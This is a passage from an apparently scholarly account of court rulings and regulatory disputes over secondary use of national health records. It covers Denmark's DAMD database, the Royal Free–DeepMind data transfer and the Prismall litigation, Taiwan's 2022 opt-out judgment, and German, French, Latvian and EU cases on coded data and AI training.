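### Denmark's four approved diseases

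The Danish General Practice Database (DAMD) ran into a different problem. Danish law allows the health authorities to approve clinical quality databases, which measure how well the health service treats a defined group of patients. Doctors must report to an approved database and do not need patients' consent. The Danish College of General Practitioners, the profession's own society, applied for approval of DAMD in February 2007. According to its application, quoted in Statens Serum Institut's *Udredning vedr. ansøgninger om godkendelse af DAMD som klinisk kvalitetsdatabase* (2014), it wanted to begin with diabetes, add other diseases and eventually cover all of general practice.

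At first, the authorities approved only the diabetes part of DAMD. Statens Serum Institut, the agency that later took over these approvals, reviewed the history in 2014. According to its summary, *Sammenfattende om* (2014), officials and the doctors' organisations agreed at a meeting in April 2007 that DAMD as a whole was a register of extracts from GPs' computers, and that the law gave no power to approve it. Officials repeated the point in 2009. They later approved databases for chronic lung disease, heart failure and depression, and in 2012 a "common database", which they understood to be the sum of the four disease databases.

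Sentinel Datafangst, a program installed in practices, did not apply these limits. It automatically copied every diagnosis, prescription, laboratory result and service from a patient's record, including diagnosis codes for sexually transmitted infections and family crises as well as diabetes. The agency acknowledged that the health authorities and everybody else involved had known this since 2007.

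The agency nevertheless concluded that its approvals had been lawful, because each covered only a defined group. Data outside those groups came under general data protection law, which was the justice ministry's responsibility, and the agency took no position on whether it permitted the rest. The agency had also corresponded mainly with the organisation that ran the database rather than directly with the data controller, the region of Southern Denmark. Each body could therefore say that another was responsible for the remaining data. The written limit had no effect for seven years because nobody had built it into the copying program or checked the program's output against it.

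The health minister and the region admitted in November 2014 that the data had been collected illegally. EDRi's *Denmark plans to preserve illegally collected medical data* (2015) describes the dispute over what to do with it from the privacy campaigners' side. The health minister did not want the database deleted. The National Archives, which can receive personal data without consent, declared it unique and ordered the region to keep it. Marianne Jelved, the culture minister, proposed sealing it for up to 230 years.

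Jelved argued that future generations should be able to document unlawful acts by the state. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, replied that several official reports had already documented them, and that the proposed seal allowed no exceptions for the first 120 years, so nobody could use the archive for that purpose until then. A later parliament could also lift the seal. EDRi's first point is persuasive. Historians might well value a complete record of a nation's visits to the doctor, but that is a reason to keep the contents of the records, which Danish patients had never had a lawful chance to decide about.

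In March 2015 the culture ministry conceded that the archives had relied on the wrong administrative order, and that the correct one listed DAMD among the records to discard. The region announced that it would delete everything at noon on 24 March. The ministry shortened the consultation on a replacement order to one working day, so that the new order would take effect on 24 March and block the deletion. Patients could still demand the removal of their own data, but this left them to correct the state's mistake.

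### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Hospitals could also share records directly with a company, without a national scheme. In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals, signed an agreement with Google, whose AI company DeepMind was to build an app called Streams. The app would warn doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden failure of the kidneys. In October the trust sent DeepMind up to four years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients and connected a live feed. The data included blood tests that GPs had sent to the trust's laboratories, so it could include people who had never been to the trust's hospitals.

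Both sides later accepted that nobody asked these patients for consent, told them or gave them a chance to opt out. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal recorded that the trust did not use the section 251 procedure either.

Streams had a serious medical purpose. DeepMind told an ethics committee that kidney injury was associated with up to 100,000 hospital deaths a year, and that the right care could prevent up to 30% of them. But Streams was hardly an AI product, since its alerts came from a standard NHS decision rule that tracked a substance in the blood. In *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), the High Court noted evidence that the rule used no AI. DeepMind did get ethical approval for a machine learning project on kidney injury, but said it never pursued it. The agreement allowed uses well beyond Streams, but on the companies' evidence, no model was trained on the records.

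The trust maintained that the Streams work was "direct care", meaning that doctors could assume a patient's consent to share information with others treating that patient. In July 2017 the ICO found that it was not direct care, because DeepMind had received 1.6 million people's records to test the app's safety, so the trust could not assume consent. The ICO also found that the trust had breached four data protection principles and had not adequately informed patients.

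The ICO held the trust responsible, as data controller, but did not fine it. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a law firm's analysis, doubts that the ICO could have done so, since a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Under the undertaking it signed, described in ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to find a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy effects and commission an audit. Streams could continue to use the data. DeepMind said that it had focused on tools for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients, and added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

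Linklaters, the law firm that carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing could count as direct care. The National Data Guardian wrote to the ICO to disagree. The High Court later accepted evidence that clinicians had looked at the records of only 200 to 300 kidney patients during the tests, alongside the patients' normal care, and regarded that as direct care. But the judge thought a claimant could realistically argue that sending everyone's records some 16 months before the app went live was not direct care.

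### Why 1.6 million people could not sue together

Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group. His first claim, under data protection law, ended after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Lloyd v Google*, which required proof of financial loss or distress for each person. In 2022 he brought a new claim for misuse of private information, where courts can award damages for loss of control of the information alone.

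English procedure allows one person to sue on behalf of many without their permission, but only if all of them have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides agreed that this meant every one of the 1.6 million had to have a realistic prospect of winning, and that the court had to ignore anything that made some members' claims stronger. The case therefore depended on whether the member with the weakest imaginable claim had a realistic prospect of winning.

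In 2023, Mrs Justice Heather Williams decided the claim over Royal Free patient records sent to DeepMind by considering the weakest case it covered. This was a patient who had gone to a Royal Free hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and may have left before being seen. The receptionist had typed in a name and part of an address, and the patient had mentioned the visit publicly, perhaps on social media. DeepMind then stored the entry securely for up to a year without anyone opening it. The judge held that this patient had no reasonable expectation of privacy in so little information and could win no more than nominal damages. The claim therefore failed for everyone, even though the trust had sent an average of over 100 messages per patient and some patients' files contained years of kidney disease.

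Prismall's lawyers argued that anything a patient tells a doctor is private, whatever it contains and whatever the patient has said elsewhere. The Court of Appeal rejected this in December 2024. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that the court accepted that people normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes, but held that misuse of private information must reach a threshold of seriousness and depends on each person's circumstances. The judges said a group claim of this kind was "always going to be very difficult to bring". Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses representative action* (2025) adds that someone who has published one medical detail may still sue over others.

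The courts also refused to let Prismall redefine the group. Williams reasoned that any smaller group would again be judged by its most trivial record, and that nobody knew what most of the records contained. The rule thus works against patients when a registry or an AI developer takes the most data, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody whose entry is almost empty. Each claim on its own is likely to be worth too little to justify a lawsuit.

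The courts did not rule that the transfer was lawful. Both sides accepted that individual patients could sue over it and might win, subject to the time limits for bringing a claim. The appeal ruling came nine years after the transfer.

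## 2012 to 2022: the Taiwan insurance database case

In August 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court ruled that people must have a way to stop the secondary use of their health insurance records. It did not require the government to ask for consent first, and it upheld the clause that lets researchers use health records without consent. The seven campaigners who brought the case challenged the law itself and did not seek damages, so they never had to show that every insured resident had an equally good claim, the requirement that defeated Andrew Prismall in England. Taipei Times (2022) reported that one of their lawyers, Weng Kuo-yen, described the case as one in which every citizen was a plaintiff.

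### Compulsory insurance and the research databases

Everyone eligible in Taiwan must join the public health insurance scheme, and by 2014 more than 99.9% of the population had joined, according to an August 2022 report in the Taipei Times. The Constitutional Court had upheld compulsory membership in an earlier case. A patient can keep a visit out of the insurer's files only by not using the insurance.

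The scheme's insurer is a government agency, the National Health Insurance Administration. In 1998 the National Health Research Institutes began building a research database from its claims. Researchers could use the database from 2000 until June 2016. Taiwan Constitutional Court's *111年憲判字第13號* (2022), known in English as Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13, describes the two ways researchers could then get the records. The insurer ran its own service centre, and it also sent claims to a data centre at the Ministry of Health and Welfare. The data centre had been supplying data since 2011 and also held birth and death reports, disability records and health surveys.

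Both centres replaced identity numbers with codes and asked applicants for proof of ethical approval. In 2019 the insurer also began letting outside applicants train AI models on coded medical images. The insurer and the ministry, rather than parliament, had written the rules for all this.

### Seven letters and four judgments

In May and June 2012 the seven campaigners, among them Tsai Chi-hsun, then secretary-general of the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, wrote to the insurer. They accepted that it needed their records to pay doctors and run the scheme, but refused to let it pass them to anyone else for other purposes. The insurer turned them down within weeks, replying that research improved health care, that the law allowed it to supply data and that strict controls protected the data.

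The campaigners had some evidence that the coding was weak. 陳 and 蔡 (2024), of the ethics centre at National Taiwan University Hospital, describe a test in which civic groups found that date of birth, visit date and sex were enough to pick out a particular person in a sample file of one million people.

The seven sued in the administrative courts, which hear disputes with government agencies, and lost in the Taipei High Administrative Court. In 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a rehearing, which they also lost, and in 2017 it dismissed their final appeal. 吳 and 許 (2019), two legal scholars at Academia Sinica, the national research academy, analyse that last ruling in *健保資料庫行政訴訟案最高行政法院106年度判字第54號判決簡評*.

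The 2017 judges found that the coded records were still personal data, because ministry officials could restore the link between a record and a person. They also accepted that people who had never had a chance to consent could, in principle, ask to be taken out later. But they thought that removing someone completely went too far, because withdrawals would bias the samples and the first departures might set off a wave of others, which they called a "broken windows" effect. They considered de-identification the more efficient way to reconcile research with privacy. The weakness in this reasoning is that they had just found de-identification to be incomplete.

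A government lawyer later told the Constitutional Court that the campaigners had also failed to specify how serious or how likely the harm was. The campaigners had tried to find out by asking to enter the ministry's centre and test whether they could locate their own records by matching them with details they already knew. The judges refused, and the insurer's lawyer said the test would have broken research ethics and the rules against bringing in data for matching.

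The 2017 judges found legal authority for the transfer to the ministry largely in the insurer's organisational act, which lists the agency's tasks. 吳 and 許 object that an act of this kind divides work among agencies and usually doesn't settle when they may restrict people's rights. Chiou Wen-tsong, who represented the campaigners, also objected that the same reasoning would let the financial regulator collect everyone's bank records.

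In December 2017 the seven petitioned the Constitutional Court. In their petition, *憲法解釋聲請書* (蔡, 邱 and colleagues, 2017), they argued that the law did not distinguish a small, single use of data from a database of the whole population, and that it left people almost no control over their data once the state had collected it.

### The case for refusing withdrawals

Taiwan's Constitutional Court heard argument on 26 April 2022. Its transcript, *憲法法庭言詞辯論筆錄* (2022), contains the fullest defence of a registry without an opt-out.

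The ministry's lawyer focused on bias. He cited an American heart disease database whose patients became older and mostly white after a health privacy law took effect, and said the distortion remained even when only 3.2% refused. About 43% of the research at the ministry's centre concerned cancer, which requires following the same patients over years, so completely unlinked data would be useless. He also said that the centre had never had a leak, that the records described doctors' work as well as patients' illnesses, and that parliament was better placed than judges to weigh these issues.

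A professor who appeared for the insurer, and said he was also speaking for researchers, argued that a study of air pollution and lung cancer in one district may have so few patients that a handful of withdrawals could hide a real effect. He said a polluter might even pay sick residents to withdraw. He added that people who opt out may end up with medicine that fits them less well, even though the insurer treats them the same as everyone else. Another lawyer for the insurer called withdrawal a form of free riding, because people who withdrew would still benefit from the research.

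The National Health Insurance Administration also defended its legal authority in its written brief, *法規範憲法審查言詞辯論書*. It argued that how much detail a statute needs depends on how heavily it restricts a right. On this view, the organisational acts and the National Health Insurance Act were enough.

The risk to small studies is real, but it supports exceptions for those studies, not a ban on all withdrawals. In a separate opinion, Justice Hwang Jau-yuan wrote that researchers already worked with a sample of two million people, and that the authorities had produced no convincing evidence of how much error withdrawals would add. Taiwan's biobank law lets volunteers withdraw, and in June 2022 the health authorities let blood donors opt out of a COVID-19 antibody study. Hwang also acknowledged that the campaigners could not point to any widespread or serious harm from the supply of data so far.

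### How the court ruled

The court normally has three months after a hearing to rule. It extended this by two months because, according to Taipei Times (2022), it expected its decision to affect the whole country. On 12 August 2022 the fifteen justices ruled on four matters and gave the authorities three years to change the law on three of them.

| Matter | Ruling | Votes | If the deadline passed |
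|---|---|---|---|
| Research exemption in the data protection act | Constitutional | 14 to 1 on clarity, 10 to 5 on proportionality | No change required |
| No independent supervisor for personal data | Inadequate protection, possibly unconstitutional | 9 to 6 | No consequence stated |
| No statutory rules on storing, transferring and supplying insurance data | Unconstitutional | 15 to 0 | No consequence stated |
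| No right to stop secondary use | Unconstitutional | 12 to 3 | People could demand a stop without a new law |

Meanwhile, the insurer could keep supplying data. The judgment did not order it to withhold even the seven petitioners' records. In *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights welcomed the opt-out but called on the insurer to stop supplying data immediately.

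### Research without consent

Article 6 of Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act prohibits the use of medical records and other health data, with exceptions. One lets government agencies and academic institutions use the data when they need them for statistics or research in medicine or public health. The data must not identify a particular person, either after the provider has processed them or when the recipient discloses them. The campaigners said this exception was too vague and broad.

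The court judged the case under the right to information privacy. In 2005 the justices had struck down a law on compulsory fingerprinting and held that the constitution lets people decide whether, when, how and to whom they disclose information about themselves. The state may restrict that right if it does so proportionately. The court applied the strictest form of the proportionality test because insurance records reveal more than fingerprints do. They can show where someone lives and moves, injuries from domestic violence or sexual assault, and the birth of children. Leaked records could harm a person's chances of getting insurance or a job.

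Under the strict test, the measure must serve an exceptionally important public interest and actually advance it, no less intrusive measure can be available, and the harm to individuals must be proportionate to the benefit. The majority held that health research met the first condition because the constitution directs the state to promote public health and medical research. Using existing records clearly helped researchers. The majority rejected full anonymity as an alternative because researchers could no longer select and compare variables within people's records. The clause instead required de-identification good enough that an ordinary person, with current technology and at reasonable cost, could not identify anyone without additional information. In the majority's view, this reduced the intrusion enough, and the benefit to public health justified what remained.

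Five justices disagreed, and Hwang wrote their main opinion. By Hwang's account, the insurer deleted only names and addresses and replaced other identifiers with codes, whereas an American health privacy rule lists eighteen kinds of information to remove. The insurer also offered researchers either the two-million-person sample or the whole population, however little data a study needed. Justice Yang Hui-chin doubted that every health study served an exceptionally important interest, citing research into removing age spots as an example. Yang also read the clause as letting researchers work with fully identifiable records, as long as they published nothing that identified a patient. A government lawyer had told the court that some studies do need identifiable records.

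Hwang's sharpest criticism was that the ruling contradicted itself. A law with an opt-out intrudes less on privacy than the same law without one, so it is hard to see how the majority could call the consent exemption the least intrusive measure and also find the missing opt-out unconstitutional. The majority distinguished a person's control before the use begins from control during and after it. The court allowed the exemption to restrict control beforehand by removing the need for consent, but held that this did not settle the question of control during and after the use. The distinction is not very satisfying as logic, but it explains how the court could uphold research without consent and still require an opt-out.

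### Why coding did not end the patient's interest

The court ruled that data remain personal if any method could restore the link to an individual, however difficult that method is, rejecting the government's long-held position that de-identification was enough to protect privacy. Insurance records vary so much from person to person that somebody could always identify a patient by extreme means, which the justices called a scientific fact. The records were therefore personal data both before and after coding, and patients kept a constitutional interest in them. Only data that nobody could link back to a person would fall outside the right.

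The Taiwanese test is nearly the opposite of the English Court of Appeal's approach in the Source Informatics case, where concealing the patient's identity ended the patient's claim. It is also stricter than the EU privacy regulators' test, which depends on who holds the data. Under the Taiwanese test, Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, would still have a say over her coded record even in a laboratory that could not identify her.

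The Constitutional Court reasoned that de-identification reduced the intrusion enough to make research without consent proportionate, but did not remove it, so patients kept the right to object. The 2017 judges had also found the records identifiable, but they treated coding as a substitute for letting people opt out, whereas the Constitutional Court found that people were entitled to both.

### A statute for the insurer and someone to watch it

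All fifteen justices agreed that the insurer lacked a proper statutory basis for supplying the data. The National Health Insurance Act let it collect records but referred to the data protection act for their storage and use. That act is a general framework for all personal data and does not regulate a national health database. Parliament had not specified who could store, transfer or supply insurance data, for what purposes or under what conditions, and had set up no safeguards against misuse. The agencies' own rules could not fill the gap. Iceland's Supreme Court had reached much the same conclusion nineteen years earlier about that country's committees and licence conditions.

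Justice Tsai Tzung-jen, in an opinion that two others joined, explained how this ruling fits with the one that upheld the research exemption. The exemption lifts a ban on those who receive health data for research, but it does not authorise an agency to hand the data over. Collecting, transferring, supplying and receiving records are separate intrusions by separate bodies, and each needs its own authority in law. Otherwise an agency with permission to collect data for one purpose could pass them along a chain of other bodies that parliament had never considered. On Tsai's reasoning, a government that wanted to train a model on the database would need authority for each transfer.

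The court was more hesitant about supervision. It held that people who have lost control of their records depend on an independent body to check that others use those records lawfully, and that this body should also examine whether a study is important enough to justify using data without consent. The majority said only that Taiwan's lack of such a body might be unconstitutional, and left legislators to choose between one general regulator and separate ones for different fields.

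Of the six dissenters on this point, five thought the warning was too weak. Hsu Tzong-li, the court's president, compared the state's approach to boarding the bus first and buying the ticket afterwards, and wrote that it should not supply sensitive data before an independent supervisor existed. The sixth, Wu Chen-huan, thought the court had gone too far, since the petitioners had not asked for a supervisor and creating one was a matter for parliament. Hwang cautioned that judges who rely too much on procedure can stop asking whether the use itself is justified, a concern that applies to any registry with an oversight committee.

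The court had left much of that question to the supervisor. It accepted in general terms that health research was important enough, and expected the supervisor to apply a strict test to each application. Until that body existed, nobody independent of the data holders was applying such a test.

### The right to stop

The data protection act let people stop the use of their data if its accuracy was in dispute, if the purpose had ended or the retention period had expired, or if the use was unlawful. None of these conditions helped the seven campaigners, whose records were accurate and still in use. The court held that people keep the right to ask for their data to be deleted, or for its use to be stopped or limited, even when the law allows others to collect it without consent. Parliament could restrict that right, but only after weighing the importance of the use against the loss of privacy.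 It had never done so, and every request was refused.

The court allowed exceptions to the right to opt out. It told legislators to specify those exceptions, along with who could ask for a stop, on what grounds, by what procedure and with what effect. Legislators could therefore exempt the district pollution study that researchers were worried about, provided they wrote down the reason, but they could not refuse everybody for the sake of convenience.

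The court also did not require opt-in consent. It accepted that, although people should in principle agree to the use of their data, a proportionate law could remove that requirement. Hwang, who wanted stronger protection than the majority gave, did not insist on prior consent either. Hwang argued that asking patients about each new project would be ideal, but that most people would keep pressing "agree" blindly. Hwang saw an opt-out as the last line of defence for people whom the state had compelled to provide their data, but expected few to use it, comparing them to Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to a cabin at Walden Pond.

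The three justices who voted against this ruling did not deny that people could object. Tsai argued mainly that the ruling was unclear, because the majority had not identified which provision it found unconstitutional, and unnecessary, because the right already followed directly from the constitution and the unanimous ruling on the missing statute covered the rest. Tsai also questioned, more briefly, the court's remedy for a missed deadline. If the legislature failed to act within three years, anyone could require the insurer to stop supplying their records for secondary use. Tsai saw this as judges writing law in parliament's place. Hwang called it the sharpest teeth in the judgment, and it was the only part that patients could use if the legislature did nothing.

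### What the judgment left open

Chang Chen-Hung, a law professor at Fu Jen Catholic University, has criticised the judgment for giving legislators little guidance. *健保資料二次使用之個人資料保護立法芻議*, an article proposing new legislation, makes the same criticism and attributes the lack of guidance to the court's method. The court reviewed the insurance act and the data protection act separately, and found that the insurance act contained too little and that the data protection act was acceptable as a general framework. It therefore said almost nothing, apart from the opt-out, about how to design protection for a health database. Chang (2023), *健康資料庫之數位資料治理*, suggests learning from the GDPR and from the European Health Data Space, which was then still a proposal.

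The criticism is largely fair, although the court did list the subjects that a new law had to cover. Ministry of Health and Welfare officials went through the list in the notes to a draft bill, *衛生福利資料管理條例草案總說明*, and tied the bill's clauses on transfers, applications and withdrawal to particular passages of the judgment. But the list left them free to choose the content. For supervision, they proposed an advisory council that the ministry itself would appoint. They also treated all lawful government work as exceptionally important, which made the court's strict test easy to pass.

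The court required legislators to define the effect of a request to stop, but did not indicate what it should be. This gap matters most for data that researchers already have. The ministry looked to English and Finnish rules and proposed that withdrawal would apply only to the future, so projects that already had a person's data could keep using them within the limits of their approval. Under that draft, a team training a model when a patient opted out could have finished training it with the patient's records included. The court had said that control continues during and after the use, which suggests a stronger right, but it did not address copies, finished studies or trained models.

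The legislature missed the August 2025 deadline, and the insurer issued interim opt-out rules (Taipei Times, 2025). A new act then passed on 2 December, according to a later Taipei Times report.

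## 2014 to 2026: rulings in Europe, South Korea and Kenya

Between 2014 and 2026, courts in Europe, South Korea and Kenya ruled on related disputes. Unlike Taiwan's court, none ordered an opt-out for a whole population. The European judges asked whether a statute set clear limits, whether a foreign government could access the records, and whether people knew who would receive their data. Kenya's High Court asked whether the public had been given a say. South Korea's Supreme Court held that customers cannot stop a company from coding their data, even though coding allows the company to use the data without consent.

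### A hospital's request in Latvia

In 1997 a surgeon at the municipal hospital in Cēsis, Latvia, sterilised a woman without her consent during a caesarean section. She later sought a settlement, and in February 2004 the hospital's director asked MADEKKI, a state agency that monitored the quality of medical care, to assess her treatment. The agency obtained her files for 1996 to 2003 from three medical institutions and wrote a report containing intimate details. The hospital received a summary, which found that nobody had broken the law. She later won 10,000 lati in damages for the sterilisation, but the Latvian courts rejected her complaint about the records. They reasoned that the agency needed patient information to do its job and that parliament had already weighed the intrusion when it wrote the law.

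She then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in nearly every European country, inside or outside the EU. The Convention lets a public authority interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only where necessary in a democratic society. In *L.H. v. Latvia* (2014), the court explained that a law allowing such interference must show clearly enough how much discretion officials have and how they may use it.

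Latvia's law was not precise enough, according to the European Court of Human Rights' legal summary of *L.H. v. Latvia* (2014). The law described the agency's tasks in general terms and set no limit on the records it could gather, so the agency collected seven years of the applicant's medical files without first considering which were relevant. The court found a violation and awarded her damages.

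Because the judges found the law deficient, they did not consider whether the intrusion was necessary. They therefore left unanswered her argument that the hospital could have sent the agency her records without her name. Under the court's approach, coding the records would matter when judges assess necessity and weigh how serious an intrusion is, but it could not make up for a statute without limits.

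The test is awkward to apply to registries. An agency investigating one operation can ask whether a file is relevant before requesting it, but a registry collects everybody's records before anyone has chosen a research question. A statute can still list the kinds of data, the recipients and the purposes, and the Icelandic and Taiwanese courts both objected that their parliaments had not specified these in enough detail.

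### Germany's central pool of insurance claims

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of December 2019 requires the statutory health insurers, which cover about 73 million people, to supply their claims data to a central database for research. The insurers send coded records through their national association. A separate trust office converts the codes into permanent ones, so the research data centre can follow a patient over the years without learning the patient's name. Patients have no right to object. Weichert, a former state data protection commissioner, argued in *Die zentrale Speicherung von Daten der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (2020) that the act created a database of the population without adequate precautions for handling it lawfully.

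An insured person asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to suspend the provisions. In such applications, the judges compare the damage from leaving a law in force if it later proves unconstitutional with the damage from suspending it if it later proves constitutional. They do not decide whether it is constitutional. In March 2020 the court refused the request (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020). It acknowledged serious privacy concerns but found that carrying out the provisions would cause no direct disadvantage, or at least no irreversible one.

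That reasoning applies better to a database, which a court can later order the centre to delete, than to a model that a developer has already trained on the records and taken away.

The Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group known by its German initials as GFF, took the dispute to the social courts, which hear cases about statutory insurance. The plaintiffs were Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, and a person with a rare disease. GFF considers public-interest research on health data sensible but objects that the law's protections for this database are too weak. For example, a rare diagnosis can identify a patient whose record carries no name. The social courts in Berlin and Frankfurt temporarily barred the collection of the plaintiffs' data, but the rulings did not protect anyone else.

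heise online's *GFF Lawsuit* reports that the main case in Berlin had been dormant since February 2023 because the research data centre was not ready, and that GFF and Kurz have now filed further briefs. In the brief that revived the case, GFF (2026) argues that the practical advantages for researchers do not justify the serious risks of storing everyone's records in one place. It also argues that the procedure has other security flaws, and that people must have an unconditional right to object, at least while the system keeps its current design.

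Under the brief's argument, the opt-out compensates for a risky design, so a safer design might weaken the case for it. For example, if insurers kept their own records and researchers sent questions to them, a breach at one centre would no longer expose 73 million people. Someone who thinks patients are owed a choice whatever the design would still support an opt-out. The case was before the Berlin court again in March 2026.

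### The 2024 act and AI training

While the Berlin case was dormant, parliament opened the database to more users through the Health Data Use Act, which took effect in March 2024. In its draft of the law, the health ministry said it wanted to make the claims data usable sooner and on a larger scale, cut bureaucratic hurdles and test ways of linking the claims to other records. The statute had previously listed the institutions that could apply for claims data. Eligibility now depends mainly on the purpose of the application, so a drug company or a software developer can apply too. In an opinion on the bill, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) counted the rules on who may use the claims data among the bill's most significant points for privacy.

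The act's list of permitted purposes includes developing AI systems for health care, and expressly covers training, validating and testing them. The list also includes health research, hospital planning and the safety of medicines. The act bars certain uses, such as deciding the terms of somebody's insurance contract.

A developer in Germany therefore does not have to argue that training a model counts as scientific research, which can be hard to show under the EDPB's six signs. Naming the purpose makes the law clearer than the Latvian judgment. But a statute can authorise training and still leave patients unsure whether the finished weights may leave the centre, who may receive them, and what happens to the weights if patients later gain a right to object.

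The law also lets patients object to the release of data from their electronic patient record to the research centre, but not to the release of their claims. The most likely reason is that patients control their electronic record and can remove documents from it, whereas the insurer already holds the claims because it has paid them. Both kinds of data arrive coded, so coding cannot explain the difference.

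The EU's health data regulation will require Germany to offer a wider opt-out. The health ministry's *Referentenentwurf*, a draft law of April 2026, would adapt German rules to that regulation. Under the draft, each data holder would derive a permanent research code from the fixed part of a person's insurance number. The code would link a person's records across different holders and allow the system to carry out that person's objection. These two functions are hard to separate because the system has to find a person's records before it can exclude them.

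### France and the American host

In France the main disputes were about who else could access the data. The Health Data Hub, a public body that gives researchers access to national health records, stored them on Microsoft's cloud service. In April 2020 a ministerial order put the hub in charge of collecting health data to fight COVID-19. Advocates of open software and others challenged the order before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, as a serious and manifest breach of privacy. On 19 June 2020 the judge who hears urgent applications rejected most of their claims but demanded further guarantees about how the hub removed patients' identities, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Health Data Hub : le Conseil d'État conforte le dispositif* (2020).

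A month later the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A group of 18 claimants, including patient associations and doctors' unions, returned to the Conseil d'État and asked it to suspend the hub's centralisation of data on more than 67 million people. According to InterHop (2020), an association that promotes open software in health care, their main complaints were that the hub had chosen Microsoft without a call for tenders and that American law applies to data that American companies hold abroad.

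In October 2020 the judge did not suspend France's health data hub, although InterHop presented the ruling as recognition that the American government could reach French health data without control. *France's Council of State calls on CNIL to assist*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the judge accepted that a risk remained but did not think it justified suspension. In deciding this, the judge took into account that the hub received only pseudonymised records and that there was an important public interest in using them during the pandemic. The judge also called on the data protection authority, the CNIL, to ensure that each use of the hub was necessary.

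Later cases raised the same concern. Two French cloud companies, Clever Cloud and Cleyrop, challenged the health minister's decision to stop seeking a technical solution, to be found within two years, that would not expose the hub's data to American authorities. The Conseil d'État (2025) rejected their claim in June 2025. In March 2026, another challenge came before the Conseil d'État, from claimants including health workers and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights group. They contested the CNIL's permission for the European Medicines Agency to study how common various diseases are in France. If the permission was not annulled, they wanted the EU's Court of Justice to examine whether the European Commission had been right to find, in 2023, that the United States protects personal data adequately.

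In April 2026 the French government chose Scaleway, a French provider, to replace Microsoft as host of the Health Data Hub, according to PYMNTS's *France Moves Health Data Hub to Domestic Cloud Provider* (2026), which cites Reuters. Moving the records reduces the risk of access under American law, but it doesn't give patients more say over which studies or models use them.

### EDPS v SRB: one file and two legal positions

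The EU's most important ruling on coded data arose from the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of the bank and had it sold to Banco Santander. Before deciding whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors, the SRB invited them to comment. Staff replaced the commenters' names with codes that only the SRB could match to people, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

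The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the Single Resolution Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside on 4 September 2025 (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The rules for EU institutions define personal data in the same way as the GDPR, so the ruling also matters for hospitals, registries and companies.

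The judges first considered whether the comments concerned particular people. They held that an opinion is by its nature about the person who holds it. This question is simple for health records because a diagnosis is about the patient.

The court then considered whether the people who wrote the comments were identifiable, and by whom. The SRB had the key, so the comments were personal data in its hands. They might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* stresses that this depends on the circumstances of each case. The court thus rejected the view that coded data are personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key, but it did not hold that coding makes them anonymous.

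Courts assess the duty to inform people separately, at the time the data is collected and from the collecting organisation's perspective, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. People need to know who will receive their information while they are still deciding whether to provide it. The SRB knew who they were when it collected their data, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to decide the SRB's remaining argument, that the EDPS had infringed its right to good administration.

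Suppose Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, lived in Lyon, and her hospital sent a coded extract to a company training a diagnostic model. The hospital would have to tell her about the company and respect whatever right to object the law gave her. But if the company could not identify her, she could not ask it what data it held about her or require it to stop using them. The hospital would therefore have to apply her refusal before it sent the extract.

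This makes the ruling attractive to AI developers. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, a law-firm article on training models with coded data, describes the ruling as a potentially significant shift, because some datasets may fall outside the GDPR for the company that receives them. The advantage is less secure for long medical histories. An employee who had read a local newspaper might recognise Ellis's row from the amputation and the dated birth of triplets. A developer who relied on the ruling would need evidence that nobody at the company could reasonably make that connection.

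The court also recognised that data can become personal again when they reach someone with the means to identify people. Publishing a model makes whatever it has memorised available to everyone, including Ellis's former neighbour. So a developer might lawfully treat the training records as anonymous and still release personal data along with the model.

### The proposed new definition of personal data

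In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

The Commission presented the change as following the court, but the second rule goes further than the judgment. It would allow an organisation to disregard what happens to data after passing it on, and trained models are normally passed on. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. Supporters can fairly answer that a small laboratory cannot predict what every future recipient will know, and that the existing test leaves it unsure of its legal duties.

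The proposal is not law, and the court's case-by-case test applies until the member states finish negotiating with the European Parliament. White reported that the member states prefer the existing definition.

### South Korea's rule on refusing to be coded

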